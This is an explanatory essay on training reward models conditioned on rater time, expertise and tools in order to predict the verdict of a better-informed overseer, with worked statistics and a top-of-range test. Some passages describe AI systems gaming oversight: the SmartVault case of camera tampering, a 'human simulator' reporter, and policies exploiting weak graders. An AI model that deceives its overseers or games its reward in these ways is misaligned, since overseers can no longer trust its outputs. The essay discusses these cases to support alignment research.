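# Conditioning reward models on rater time and expertise to predict a better overseer

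## Reward models, their raters, and the need for a better overseer

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a numerical score to the output of another AI system, usually a language model. It learns to score from human judgments of earlier outputs. To train the language model, developers have it produce answers, score them with the reward model, and use an optimisation algorithm to make high-scoring answers more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. Nathan Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book, divides it into three steps: training a language model that can follow a user's questions, collecting human preferences and fitting a reward model to them, and optimising the language model against that reward model.

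A rater is a person, or a model standing in for one, who judges AI outputs for training. The overseer is whoever's judgment the AI system learns to satisfy. In ordinary RLHF, the overseer is roughly the typical rater, as inferred by the reward model from the data. One proposal for doing better is to record the time, expertise and tools the rater had for each judgment, then use the reward model to predict how a rater with more time or skill than anyone in the data would judge.

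### From comparisons to scores

Reward models matter most where nobody can write down a test of quality. Automatic checks can test a program but not a short story or a research plan, so developers ask people to judge those. Usually a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Some interfaces allow finer gradations. Lambert's *Preference Data* describes early work at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in which raters placed each preference on an eight-point scale. The developers still reduced each rating to a binary label, with one answer chosen and the other rejected, before they trained the reward model.

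A statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 turns these choices into scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. If r(A) is 2 and r(B) is 1, the formula predicts that a rater will choose A about 73% of the time. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding five points to both leaves the prediction the same.

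Training fits the scores to the raters' recorded choices. For each comparison, the algorithm uses the formula to compute the probability that the current scores gave to the rater's choice, then adjusts the model to raise it. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. In the example it is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B, so surprising choices change the scores more. After many thousands of comparisons, the predicted frequencies match the observed ones about as closely as the model's capacity and the data permit. The formula includes nothing about the rater, so a choice made in five seconds has the same effect on the scores as one made after an hour's checking.

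### A prediction about people

The formula also has no term for whether A is correct. Suppose 100 raters compare two proofs, one fluent with a hidden gap and the other clumsy but valid, and 70 of them pick the fluent one. The best-fitting difference in scores is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, in favour of the invalid proof. A million more raters of the same kind would make that estimate more precise, but the invalid proof would still score higher.

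Carelessness instead weakens the preference recorded in the labels. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models a rater who attends to a comparison with probability η and otherwise flips a coin. If attentive raters prefer A with probability p, the observed rate is ηp + (1 − η)/2. With p at 90% and η at one half, 70% of the labels favour A, and the difference in scores shrinks from 2.20 to 0.85. With enough data, A still ranks higher for any η above zero. If most raters make the same mistake, however, the ranking reverses, and averaging over more raters does not help.

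Reward models learn both kinds of error, along with much that is not exactly error. Lambert notes that the chosen answer in a comparison is often not correct in any absolute sense, only better than the alternative. Lambert's *Lecture 8* lists what a single score has to reflect, including helpfulness, honesty, tone, length, the rater's psychology and culture, and the interface the rater used. Known biases include favoring long answers and answers that agree with the user's stated beliefs.

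These flaws matter more because developers train against the score rather than only using it to describe outputs. Training finds outputs that score well for any reason, including outputs that the raters misjudge. Evans said in a 2017 talk, *Predicting Slow Judgment*, that optimising for quick judgments might work well at first because they correlate with slow ones, but that the two will ultimately diverge.

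Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, measured a divergence of this sort, with language models in both roles. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write short stories, with the same model as the grader and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert. The expert's scores rose at first but began to fall within a few hundred steps as training on the weak grader's scores continued. At its best point, this run achieved only 8% of the improvement from training directly on the expert's scores. In another setting, where Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for alignment experiments, the figure was 39%. No human raters took part, so the result applies to people only by analogy, but it gives some idea of how much the choice of overseer can matter.

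### Work that raters cannot check

The wider problem, which researchers call scalable oversight, is how to supervise models that may be more capable than their supervisors. In one version of the problem, the work is too difficult for any person to judge. Ye and Benton take up the other version, in which a competent person could judge the work, but there are too few such people or a full evaluation takes too long.

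A shortage of time already affects how people review work that other people produce. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), expert scientists commented on human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Several remarked that the AI reviewers had opened the authors' code. One wrote that a human reviewer would not have opened the code to find the problem the AI reported, which, if real, meant the paper's core data were wrong. Another admitted to not reading code regularly because of the time it takes. These individual comments don't measure how often this happens, but they describe a familiar problem, in which a judgment goes wrong because nobody had time to look at the available evidence.

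Rating is harder when the evidence the rater sees is misleading. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, gives the standard example. An AI system operates the SmartVault, a vault that protects a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show for a given sequence of actions. People judge the forecast videos, a second model (in effect a reward model) learns to predict their judgments, and the system searches for actions whose forecast video people will rate highly. Some action sequences keep the diamond safe, but others swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera and produce a video that looks just as good.

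To forecast the video correctly, the predictor must have represented the tampering internally. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a "reporter", a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. Developers would train it on simple cases where people know the answer. Two very different reporters would answer those cases correctly. The direct translator puts what the predictor has represented into terms a person understands. The human simulator answers with what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions.

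Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compares the human simulator and the direct translator in two worlds. In one, the diamond is safe, and in the other, a thief has taken it and hacked the camera so that the pictures are identical. When asked whether the diamond is on the pedestal, the human simulator answers yes in both worlds, while the direct translator answers yes in the first and no in the second.

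The honest reporter and the human simulator give the same answers on the simple training cases, so the data cannot favour the honest one. If the raters made mistakes, the data favour the human simulator, because it reproduces them. Christiano and colleagues mostly set rater error aside, since the difficulty remains without it. The problem is worse for an ordinary reward model, because its raters do make mistakes and its stated objective is to predict what they will choose, so training directly rewards a human simulator.

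They also consider using more cameras and more attentive people. They think this is worth doing but don't rely on it, because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might defeat any given level of care. The same objection applies to improving the overseer by giving raters more time. Ten extra hours with a video help only if the tampering left a trace in what the rater can examine.

### A ten-hour review that nobody made

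For example, suppose a company trains an AI system to write patches (changes to an existing program). The company gives reviewers 2, 10 or 30 minutes to approve or reject each patch, and records the time limit with each verdict. It then trains a reward model on all the reviews, using the patch and the time limit as inputs. For the same patch, the model can make one prediction for a 2-minute review and another for a 30-minute review.

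Suppose a patch changes how a website stores login sessions, and 90% of reviewers who spend 2 minutes on it would approve it, compared with 70% of those who spend 10 minutes and 50% of those who spend 30. Approval falls because the longer reviewers follow the code, the more likely they are to find a flaw. The company enters 600 minutes to predict the verdict of a 10-hour review, although nobody in the data spent more than 30 minutes on a patch, a twentieth of that time. If the prediction is accurate, the company can train its system to satisfy a reviewer who reads the whole module, writes new tests and tries to break the result, without employing such a reviewer. For 10,000 patches, this would save 100,000 hours of review, or about a year's work for fifty people.

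The invented figures keep falling, but real ones may level off. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had three Claude models review 90 patches written by AI agents for Django, a web framework, at low, medium and high effort settings. All 90 patches had passed the benchmark's original tests, but 55 were wrong according to the final labels. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 67% of the wrong patches at low effort and 45% at high. Its result at medium was within two percentage points of high, so almost all of the improvement came between low and medium effort. Anyone who extended that curve to an even more diligent reviewer would predict that it would still accept a great many wrong patches.

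This result is tentative, partly because the study varied an effort setting rather than the hours a person spends. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the task description may not have required what the failing test checks, and without those patches the study no longer supports the claim that high effort catches more errors than low. Two of the three authors also work for a firm whose software includes an AI review step of this kind. Still, the study's curve has roughly the shape that the proposal would have to handle.

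### Three uses of rater attributes

Rater attributes are the recorded facts about how a judgment was made: time spent, expertise, access to tools and stated confidence. The 10-hour request is one of three ways a developer might use them, and the other two are much safer.

The most modest approach is to give good raters more weight. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) point out in *The Expertise Problem* that standard RLHF methods assume all judgments come from the same distribution, although reliability depends on who the rater is and how well their specialism fits the task. Weighting methods drop this assumption. In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Agarwal, Shejole and colleagues (2026) estimate both the reliability of each rater and the scores of the outputs from the same comparisons. *REALM* (2026) presents a method that learns one expertise number per rater while fine-tuning a language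 model, without using any correct answers. In tests where the experimenters knew each rater's true reliability, the method ranked the raters correctly every time. On four datasets with more than two answer options, it estimated a rater whose true value was 0.9 at between 0.81 and 0.99, but on a two-option dataset it estimated even the reliable rater at 0.28. This kind of weighting brings the overseer closer to the best raters in the pool, but it cannot supply a judgment that nobody in the pool could make.

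A developer can also ask the model to predict the judgment of a rater within the observed range, meaning the attribute values, and combinations of values, that occur in the training data. The company might ask how a 30-minute reviewer would judge a patch that has only had 2-minute reviews. Evans worked on such a problem. He wrote h(x; t) for a person's guess about question x after time t, and h*(x) for the judgment after long deliberation and research. For example, a person judging a politician's claim about cutting state government puts the probability that it is true at 50% after 20 seconds, 40% after a minute and 25% after nine minutes, and settles on zero after full research. Quick judgments take less time to collect, so the plan was to collect many of them and only a few slow ones, and to train a model to predict the missing slow ones. Because the dataset contains some slow judgments,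 a developer can hold a few back to check the predictions.

Only requests outside the observed data are extrapolation, and the 10-hour request is one of them. A request can also be extrapolation if each value occurs in the data but the combination does not. For example, if the company has 30-minute reviews from junior programmers and 2-minute reviews from security specialists, predicting the verdict of a specialist with 30 minutes is extrapolation. What counts as extrapolation also depends on which reviews the company pays for. If it paid for fifty 10-hour reviews and trained on them, its 10-hour request would become the sort of problem that Evans studied.

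Without those fifty reviews, the model has no example of what a person does with a second hour. Its answer depends on the assumptions it uses to extrapolate from 30 minutes to 10 hours, and on whether the request elicits something other than the human simulator or only a more diligent version of it. Experiments in which weak language models supervise stronger ones address a related question, since their training judgments are also worse than the judgments wanted. The company would find a bad answer hard to detect, because it would need some 10-hour reviews to check the predicted 10-hour verdicts.

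## The proposal and how such a model would be built

The company's request for a 10-hour verdict combines two ideas with separate histories. One is to train an AI system on what a person would think after long reflection, rather than on their first reaction. The other is to make the amount of reflection an input that a developer can set. No published design seems to combine them for a reward model. The existing work is a handful of essays, one research project with data, and some forum remarks.

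### Where the idea comes from

The model's prediction target comes from Paul Christiano. His Arbital essay *Approval directed agents* proposes an alternative to goal-directed AI, using the example of an agent called Arthur who works for a person called Hugh. For each possible action, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give "if he considered it at length", and takes the action with the highest estimate. In a later Arbital essay, *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano defines the target as the extent to which the operator would consider an action good upon reflection, and notes that a formal version would need definitions of "the operator" and "upon reflection". Rater attributes are one possible way to define both, since they specify who is judging and for how long.

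Christiano also defined a stricter notion he called considered judgment. It is the answer a person reaches after spending a few days on a question with ordinary tools and an oracle that instantly returns the person's own considered judgment on any other question. The definition is deliberately circular, in that a considered judgment is one that doesn't change when the person can consult it. In practice, a predictive model would serve as the oracle. About 1% of the time, the person would do the work and their answer would be added to the training data. Otherwise, the model would predict the answer. The improvement comes from the oracle's help, so the model doesn't have to predict what a person would conclude after working on a question for longer than anyone has.

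Evans measured reflection by time, imagining an agent that takes whatever action a person would approve of most after, say, five days of thought. One obstacle was that slow judgments take a long time to collect, up to five hours for one label according to *Predicting Slow Judgments*, the project page of Ought, the research organisation that worked with him. Slow judgments also draw on mathematics, experiments and moral deliberation, which a model may be unable to reproduce. Evans therefore gave his model both the question, x, and a person's quick judgment, h(x; 20 seconds), from which it predicts the slow judgment, h*(x).

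The scheme aims to predict a particular person's judgment. If Alice and Bob both make quick guesses, Bob's guesses serve as evidence about what Alice would eventually conclude. Evans considered using the truth as the target instead, but he was ultimately interested in judgments that depend on preferences, which may have no true answer. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) reports the project's experiments, which used factual questions. One of the next steps in Evans's slides is a task where a person judges whether A or B is better, which is the kind of judgment reward models learn from.

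In October 2019, participants in an online discussion of AI alignment imagined a question-answering model that gives the answer an average person would reach after 10 minutes. The time could be raised without limit, and they considered setting it to 1,000 days. One participant objected that longer thought takes people into states of mind that the 10-minute examples don't cover, unless it only repeats the same steps, as long multiplication does. The person who had posed the question pointed out that most of the model's training would come from other text, including some, such as research papers, that took a year of thought to produce. Nobody in the exchange proposed a way to train such a model or suggested using it to score outputs.

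The robotics researcher Eric Jang gave the general recipe in a 2021 blog post, *Just Ask for Generalization*. To get predictions under a condition g* that never occurs in the data, he suggests training one large model on many related conditions, with the condition as an input, then entering g* and relying on the model to generalise. The condition should divide the data meaningfully but still let the model generalise to held-out values, and he thinks natural-language descriptions do this well. His examples mostly concern agents that act, including game players conditioned on skill, so the recipe applies to raters only by analogy.

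The closest statement of the full proposal is a one-paragraph comment in *rats's Shortform* by the forum user rats, who calls the idea "extrapolated reward". People first reward a model's answers in the normal way. They then re-examine some or all of the answers more carefully, perhaps discovering that one they liked was deceptive, and repeat this with more resources each time. The model predicts the limit of this series, which is the reward people would give with infinite time to think, and acts on that prediction. The comment includes no method for estimating the limit and no experiment.

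### What to record about each judgment

To build the system, the company with the code patches would first need to record more than an approval or a rejection for each patch. One entry might look like this.

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Item | Patch that changes how a website stores login sessions |
| Rater | Reviewer 17 |
| Time allowed | 10 minutes, assigned at random |
| Time taken | 7 minutes 40 seconds of active work |
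| Expertise | 84% on an exam in login security; four years in the field |
| Tools | Could run tests; no web search, no AI assistant |
| Earlier judgment | Approved after 2 minutes |
| Verdict | Reject |
| Reason | Old sessions survive a change of password |
| Stated confidence | 70% |

The time limit and the time taken need separate fields because the company controls only the limit. If it assigns limits at random, 30-minute and 2-minute reviews cover the same mix of patches, so a difference in their verdicts is an effect of the limit. Reviewers choose how long they actually take, and may take longer because a patch is confusing. They may also stop well before the limit. Evans saw participants mostly use far less time than they had, so a model that learned from limits alone might correctly predict that a reviewer with 10 hours stops after one.

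Expertise is harder to quantify. A job title is easy to record but is a poor measure of skill on a particular kind of patch. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), in which people and AI systems write detailed descriptions of videos, used exams on held-out material. New raters typically needed 1.5 to 3 months of paid training to reach 90% accuracy. The company could instead infer expertise from the raters' judgments, as *REALM* does. *REALM* gives each rater an estimate between 0 and 1, so the obvious value for the company to request is 1. But that estimate comes from the same raters' labels, so a mistake that most of them share could be counted as skill.

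Written reasons take more time to collect, but they show what a longer review adds. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for reward models that judge AI agents operating computers, required raters to give a written reason with every verdict. The reasons discouraged snap judgments and gave senior reviewers something to examine when raters disagreed. Evans thought that predicting slow judgments without a quick one to start from would require data on how people deliberate, such as their notes and search histories.

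The company should record each reviewer's stated confidence but not condition the model on it. Reviewers report their confidence after judging, so it depends on the patch as well as on the reviewer. If the company asks the model to predict a verdict given with 99% confidence, it may get the verdict typical of easy patches or of overconfident reviewers. It would be better to have the model predict confidence as a second output.

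### Several judgments from one rater

If the 2-minute reviews come from Alice and the 30-minute reviews from Bob, the model can't separate the effect of time from the difference between Alice and Bob. So the company should ask some reviewers to judge the same patch repeatedly. In the Ought and Oxford project, each participant answered a question under four successive time limits, which were 20, 60, 180 and 540 seconds for political claims.

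Asking the same reviewer for repeated verdicts introduces its own bias, because someone who approved a patch after 2 minutes may be reluctant to reverse that verdict at 10. The company can measure this by giving other reviewers the full 30 minutes without asking for an early verdict. In a tiered system like the one for video descriptions, the second person sees the first person's work and earns a bonus for fixing mistakes. This is a good way to catch errors, but the second person's judgment is then influenced by seeing the first judgment and having a financial reason to disagree with it, as well as by greater skill. The record should therefore include what the rater had already seen.

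Most of the judgments will have to be quick. If the company divides 1,000 hours equally among three time limits, it gets 10,000 two-minute reviews, 2,000 ten-minute reviews and about 670 thirty-minute reviews. Another 330 hours would add only 33 ten-hour reviews. In typical preference data, even the longest judgments are shorter than thirty minutes. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for studying training from human feedback, offered crowd workers 25 cents per comparison and estimated that each would take no more than a minute on average. Predicting a 10-hour judgment from one-minute judgments means extrapolating by a factor of 600.

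### The training objective

An ordinary reward model computes r(x, y), the score of output y for prompt x. A rater-conditioned reward model takes the rater's identity or attributes as a further input, so the score becomes r(x, y, a), where a is the list of attributes. For comparisons, the Bradley–Terry formula becomes:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x, a) = σ(r(x, y₁, a) − r(x, y₂, a))

Training minimises the sum of the usual penalties, each with the attributes of the rater who made that choice:

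L = −Σᵢ ln σ(r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺, aᵢ) − r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻, aᵢ))

Here yᵢ⁺ is the output the rater chose in comparison i and yᵢ⁻ is the one the rater rejected. When a rater approves or rejects a single patch, the probability of approval is σ(r(x, y, a)).

If the model only adds a term for the rater's attributes, so that r(x, y, a) = q(x, y) + s(a), then s(a) cancels when two outputs are compared, and the model predicts the same choice from a novice as from an expert. If it instead multiplies the score by a positive reliability parameter β(a), so that r(x, y, a) = β(a)q(x, y), better raters choose the higher-scoring output more consistently, but every rater still has the same favourite. Neither form can represent a fluent but invalid proof that 70% of quick raters prefer and 70% of slow raters reject. The difference in scores would have to change from +0.85 to −0.85 as time increases, so the effect of time must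 depend on the content of the proof. A large neural network that takes the proof and the attributes together as input can learn this dependence if the data contain enough reversals.

Comparisons also don't determine the overall level of the scores, because adding any amount that depends only on the prompt and the attributes changes no prediction. So the company can't subtract a 10-minute score from a 600-minute score to find out whether reviewers who spend longer are stricter. It can still compare two outputs at 600 minutes, which is all that training usually requires. Collecting approvals and rejections would fix the level.

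### Choosing the overseer and training against it

After training, the company picks a query value a* that describes the overseer it wants, such as one with 600 minutes, a 98% exam score and every available tool. The idea of a rater better than any real one has a precedent in statistics. *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (2021) describes a model that gives each rater a real number for expertise. Performance improves as the number goes to plus infinity, and as it goes to minus infinity the rater gives wrong labels on purpose. It is easy to set the number very high, but the model treats an item as equally difficult for everyone, which is implausible for a patch that a security specialist finds simple and a page designer can't follow.

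The scale used for review time also matters. In minutes, 600 is twenty times the longest review in the data, but on a logarithmic scale the step from 30 to 600 is only slightly larger than the span from 2 to 30. The company could also write the attributes as text, as Jang suggests. A language model's training text includes descriptions of long security audits even if the review data include none, though those descriptions may reflect the audits' reputation more than their actual verdicts.

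More expertise isn't always an improvement. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes raters who extend the developers' own judgment, raters who provide evidence, and raters who have authority over what the system should do. Predicting a better-informed overseer makes most sense for raters who provide evidence, because a specialist can know more about a question such as whether a patch leaks passwords. But if raters are there because the public should have a say in how a chatbot discusses religion, replacing their ratings with the predicted ratings of a theologian who had 10 hours would take that say away.

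Reinforcement learning then proceeds as usual, except that the reward model scores every patch as r(x, y, a*), with a* held constant. The developer usually also penalises the system for moving too far from its original behaviour. The system can exploit any error in the prediction at a*, and it will soon write patches unlike those in the original data, so the company has to keep collecting reviews of the new patches at 2, 10 and 30 minutes. Ought wanted its predictors to recognise unfamiliar cases and ask a person for guidance. To approximate this, the company could train several reward models and send a patch to a reviewer whenever their scores at 600 minutes disagree. Agreement would be weaker evidence, since models with the same design and data can make the same mistake.

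### Three ways to reach ten hours

The simplest method is to enter 600 in the time field. This requires no additional model and can use everything the network has learned about code and reviewers. However, no term in the training objective refers to 600 minutes, so the score depends on how the network extrapolates. A model built from decision trees would treat 600 like the largest times in its data. A neural network might continue a trend in a straight line or respond less predictably to the unfamiliar number. The company would see only the score, not the extrapolation behind it.

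Fitting a curve makes that assumption explicit. The company asks the model for predictions at 2, 10 and 30 minutes, where it has data, then fits a formula to them and extends it to 600 minutes. For the login patch, the model predicts 90%, 70% and 50% approval. In one formula, the log-odds of approval (the logarithm of approvals divided by rejections) fall linearly with the logarithm of time. This formula fits all three figures to within one percentage point and gives 8% approval at 600 minutes. In another, approval declines quickly at first and then levels off. That formula fits the three figures exactly and gives 44%. The existing reviews can't show whether nearly every careful reviewer would reject the patch or almost half would accept it.

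Based on Evans's setup, a model could predict how a reviewer's fast judgment would change with more time. The model receives the patch, the reviewer's early verdict and perhaps the reason for it, and predicts the same reviewer's verdict after spending three times as long. To go beyond the data, which stop at 30 minutes, the company feeds each prediction back in as the new early verdict. If each tripling lowers the log-odds by 0.85, as the step from 10 to 30 minutes did, approval of the login patch falls to 30% at 90 minutes, 16% at 270 and 7% at 810. Jang describes a related project in which he and colleagues trained a network to predict improved behaviour from a video of a worse attempt.

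This last method has the advantage that it starts from a real person's reaction to the specific patch. It can also learn what makes people change their minds, such as a failing test, which may generalise better than a trend in averages. But it needs a fast human judgment for every new output. At two minutes each, 100,000 patches would take more than 3,300 hours, so in practice the company would have to predict the fast judgment too, and would lose much of that advantage. Repeating the step is also risky, because small errors accumulate and the method assumes that later hours of review change verdicts in the same way as the first 30 minutes did.

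### The top-of-range test

The company can test its model's extrapolation on a smaller scale without paying for 10-hour reviews. In a top-of-range test, it holds out all the 30-minute reviews, trains the model on the 2-minute and 10-minute ones, and has it predict the verdicts at 30 minutes. It then compares the predictions with the held-out reviews. There seems to be no published test of this kind for a reward model trained on human preferences.

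The natural baseline for the result is the same model's prediction at 10 minutes, which assumes that the extra 20 change nothing. If entering 30 predicts the hidden verdicts no better than entering 10, the time field hasn't helped. A second model, trained with some of the 30-minute reviews included, shows roughly how well anyone could do. Suppose the error rate on the hidden verdicts is 30% for the 10-minute prediction, 24% for the 30-minute prediction, and 20% for the second model. Extrapolation has then achieved six of the possible ten percentage points of improvement. The company should also report separate results for the patches on which reviewers changed their minds, because a model can score well overall by being right about the many patches where time makes no difference.

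The developer has to choose the method before looking at the hidden reviews. If they try twenty curves and keep the one that matches, they have used those reviews for training. They should also hide reviews from the best-qualified reviewers, and then reviews that combine the best reviewers with the longest time limit, because accurately predicting the effect of more time is weak evidence that the model can predict the effect of more skill.

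This differs from the usual test on new raters. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) presents a model that predicts individual raters' ratings, and evaluates it on raters it had seen and raters it hadn't. An unseen rater may be no more careful or skilled than the others, so a model can pass that test without predicting a better judgment than those it learned from.

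The hidden judgments have to be good, so the test takes a lot of skilled labor. For *OSReward*, six computer-science graduate students first spent time using the applications. Three of them then independently judged each recording that passed an initial filter, and experienced researchers settled the disagreements. The work took roughly 800 hours. A company with labels like these would be tempted to train on them, and could once the test was over.

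Even if the method clearly passes this test, its prediction of the 10-hour verdict remains uncertain. In the login example, a straight line in the log-odds through the first two figures predicts 48% approval at 30 minutes. The actual rate in the hidden reviews is 50%, so the method passes. But the levelling curve also fits all three figures, and the two predictions differ by 36 percentage points at 600 minutes. The test covered only a threefold increase in time, while going from 30 minutes to 10 hours is a twentyfold increase. Reviewers may also use the extra hours differently. In 30 minutes they read more of the code, but in 10 hours they can build a copy of the website and attack it, and the shorter reviews contain no examples of what such an attack would reveal.

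Some errors don't depend on time. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) treats mistakes from haste or inattention as a tractable problem, but warns that people can give poor feedback on difficult examples even with perfect information and extended time. The top-of-range test can't detect such errors because the hidden judgments contain them too. A human simulator would pass the test if it simulated the more careful people well. In the SmartVault, most raters would report that the diamond is safe after 30 minutes with a convincing fake video, and a model that predicted this would get a perfect score.

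## Statistical assumptions behind the extrapolation

A top-of-range test checks predictions only one step past the training data, and the company wants to extrapolate much further. To trust a prediction of the verdict a reviewer would reach after 10 hours, it has to assume that the effect of time follows a known curve beyond 30 minutes, that slow reviews in its records differ from quick ones because of the time spent, and that time and skill combine in a predictable way. It also has to assume that the mistakes reviewers share get smaller as they work longer. Otherwise, the 10-hour verdict might be no better than a quicker one, even if the model predicts it perfectly.

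### The shape of the curve

Take an invented dataset in which the company later learned which patches were sound, so it can count how often reviewers were right. They were right about 60% of patches after 1 minute, 68% after 5 minutes and 76% after 25 minutes. Each fivefold increase in time adds eight percentage points, so accuracy A lies on a straight line in the logarithm of time t, measured in minutes:

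A(t) = 0.60 + 0.08 · log₅ t

An S-curve in log time passes through the same three points:

A(t) = 0.52 + 0.32 / (1 + (5/t)^0.683)

Its floor is 0.52, its ceiling is 0.84, and it is halfway between them at 5 minutes.

| Minutes | Straight line | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 25 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 125 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| 625 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| 15,625 | 1.08 | 0.84 |

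At 625 minutes, a little over 10 hours, the S-curve predicts about twice as many reviewer mistakes as the line does. The line gives impossible accuracies above 100% only after about 52 hours, so those values don't show that it is wrong at 10 hours.

The straight line's confidence interval doesn't help much here because it allows for chance variation in the reviews but assumes the line is the right model. With 1,000 reviews at each of the three time limits, the standard formula gives a 95% interval of 0.86 to 0.98 at 625 minutes. The S-curve fits the data equally well, but its prediction of 0.83 lies outside that interval. King and Zeng (2006) warn in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* that statistical models that fit the data well can yield conclusions that rest mostly on convenient assumptions few people would defend if they noticed them. They also prove that inferences depend more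 on the choice of model the farther they are from the data.

The company could pay for some longer reviews to find out which curve is right. At 125 minutes, the curves differ by only three percentage points, and it would take about 600 reviews, or 1,250 hours of work, for that gap to reach two standard errors. At 625 minutes, the gap is nine points, so about 70 reviews, or 730 hours, would be enough. If the company cares about 10-hour reviews, collecting a few of them takes less work than measuring the curve precisely at 2 hours.

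Knowing why accuracy improves would also help. A ceiling of 0.84 makes sense if 16% of the patches have flaws that leave no trace in what a reviewer can examine, as with the convincing fake video in the SmartVault. If reviewers can find every flaw given enough time, accuracy may keep rising. Only experiments that give people different amounts of time can show which is true of a particular task.

### Slow reviews and extra time

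Many companies will have logs of how long each reviewer chose to take, rather than data from assigned time limits. The pattern in those logs can be the reverse of the effect of giving reviewers more time.

In another invented dataset, half the patches are easy and half are hard. The difficulty lies in a separate module that reviewers open but that isn't in the reward model's input, so the model can't distinguish the two kinds. Reviewers spend 20 minutes on 80% of the hard patches and 20% of the easy ones, and 2 minutes on the rest.

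| Time | Accuracy on easy patches | Accuracy on hard patches | Accuracy in the logs | Accuracy if a coin flip had set the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 90% | 50% | 82% | 70% |
| 20 minutes | 95% | 65% | 71% | 80% |

Extra time helps with both easy and hard patches, but the slow reviews in the logs are 11 points less accurate than the quick ones because most slow reviews are of hard patches. A model trained on these logs would predict that a 10-hour reviewer would be even less accurate.

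The difference is between conditioning on the time a reviewer took and intervening to set it. Let x be the patch, v the verdict, t the time, and u anything that affects both the time and the verdict but that the model can't infer from x. A model that learns from the logs estimates

P(v | x, reviewer took t) = Σᵤ P(v | x, t, u) · P(u | x, t)

while the company wants

P(v | x, company sets t) = Σᵤ P(v | x, t, u) · P(u | x)

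The formulas differ only in the last factor. In the logs, a long review is evidence that the patch was hard. If the model could determine the difficulty from the patch, t would give it no further information about u, and the two formulas would agree. The problem is therefore smaller for a more capable model, or for one that can also open the other module.

Part of u comes from differences between reviewers, as when Alice's quick reviews are compared with Bob's slow ones. Suppose careful reviewers take 20 minutes and are right 85% of the time, while hurried ones take 2 minutes and are right 70% of the time, and neither group's accuracy depends on how long they spend. Estimating the effect of the extra time by comparing the two groups in the logs would give 15 points, although the true effect is zero.

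Both sources of confusion are common. According to *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models*, the time needed to judge whether a biomedical article is relevant depends on the article's length and complexity and on the rater. In the drift-diffusion model, a standard psychological account of quick choices, close calls tend to take longer. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025), which analyses reward models in causal terms, notes that a few earlier projects had given reward models information about the user, but none had examined this kind of hidden confounding. It recommends replacing passive data gathering with targeted interventions that control the hidden factors.

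Randomizing time limits is an intervention of this kind. It makes the distribution of u the same under every limit, so comparisons between limits are valid even if u remains unknown.

Reviewers still choose how much of the time limit to use. Suppose that raising the limit from 10 minutes to 30 raises the average time taken from 6 minutes to 12, and raises accuracy by three points. Dividing the gain in accuracy by the extra time taken gives half a point per minute. That figure is an average over the reviewers who used the extra time, and it assumes that the limit affects verdicts only through the minutes used. A tight limit might also make people anxious, or lead them to skip steps they would have had time for. The company could disable the approval button until the full time has passed, but it would then pay some reviewers to wait.

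Randomization doesn't extend the observed range either, since even a perfect experiment with limits of 10 and 30 minutes contains no 10-hour reviews. Expertise is harder to randomize than time. The company can give a randomly chosen half of its reviewers a course in login security, but it can't randomly assign ten years of experience in the field. Reviewers who lasted ten years may have been better at the work from the start, in which case the model would wrongly attribute that advantage to their experience.

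### Combinations missing from the data

Rater time and expertise can each vary widely in the data even if some combinations of the two never appear. For example, a company might have 5,000 ten-minute patch reviews by novices, 1,000 by experts, and 200 expert audits that took 100 hours each, but no 100-hour reviews by novices.

A common way to define the limit of the data is to plot each review as a point, with time on one axis and expertise on the other, and take the convex hull, which is the region a rubber band stretched around all the points would enclose. Any prediction for a point outside the hull is extrapolation. Here the reviews sit at three corners of a rectangle, so the hull is a triangle, and the novice with 100 hours is at the fourth corner, outside it.

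Suppose that with ten minutes, novices are right 55% of the time and experts 70%, and that with 100 hours, experts are right 90% of the time. A model that adds separate effects of time and expertise on the log-odds assumes that extra time multiplies everyone's odds of being right by the same factor, so it predicts that novices with 100 hours would be right 82.5% of the time. If extra time doesn't help people who don't know what to look for, the figure would still be 55%. If novices used the time to study the subject and then judged about as well as the experts, it would be about 90%. All three figures are consistent with every review the company has, because the data don't show how the effect of time depends on skill.

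The company is more likely to lack reviews by experts who spent 10 hours, because expert time is expensive. The problem gets worse with each attribute the company adds. If it wants a reviewer in the top tenth for time, exam score, years in the field, familiarity with the codebase and quality of tools, and these vary independently, only one review in 100,000 will qualify on all five.

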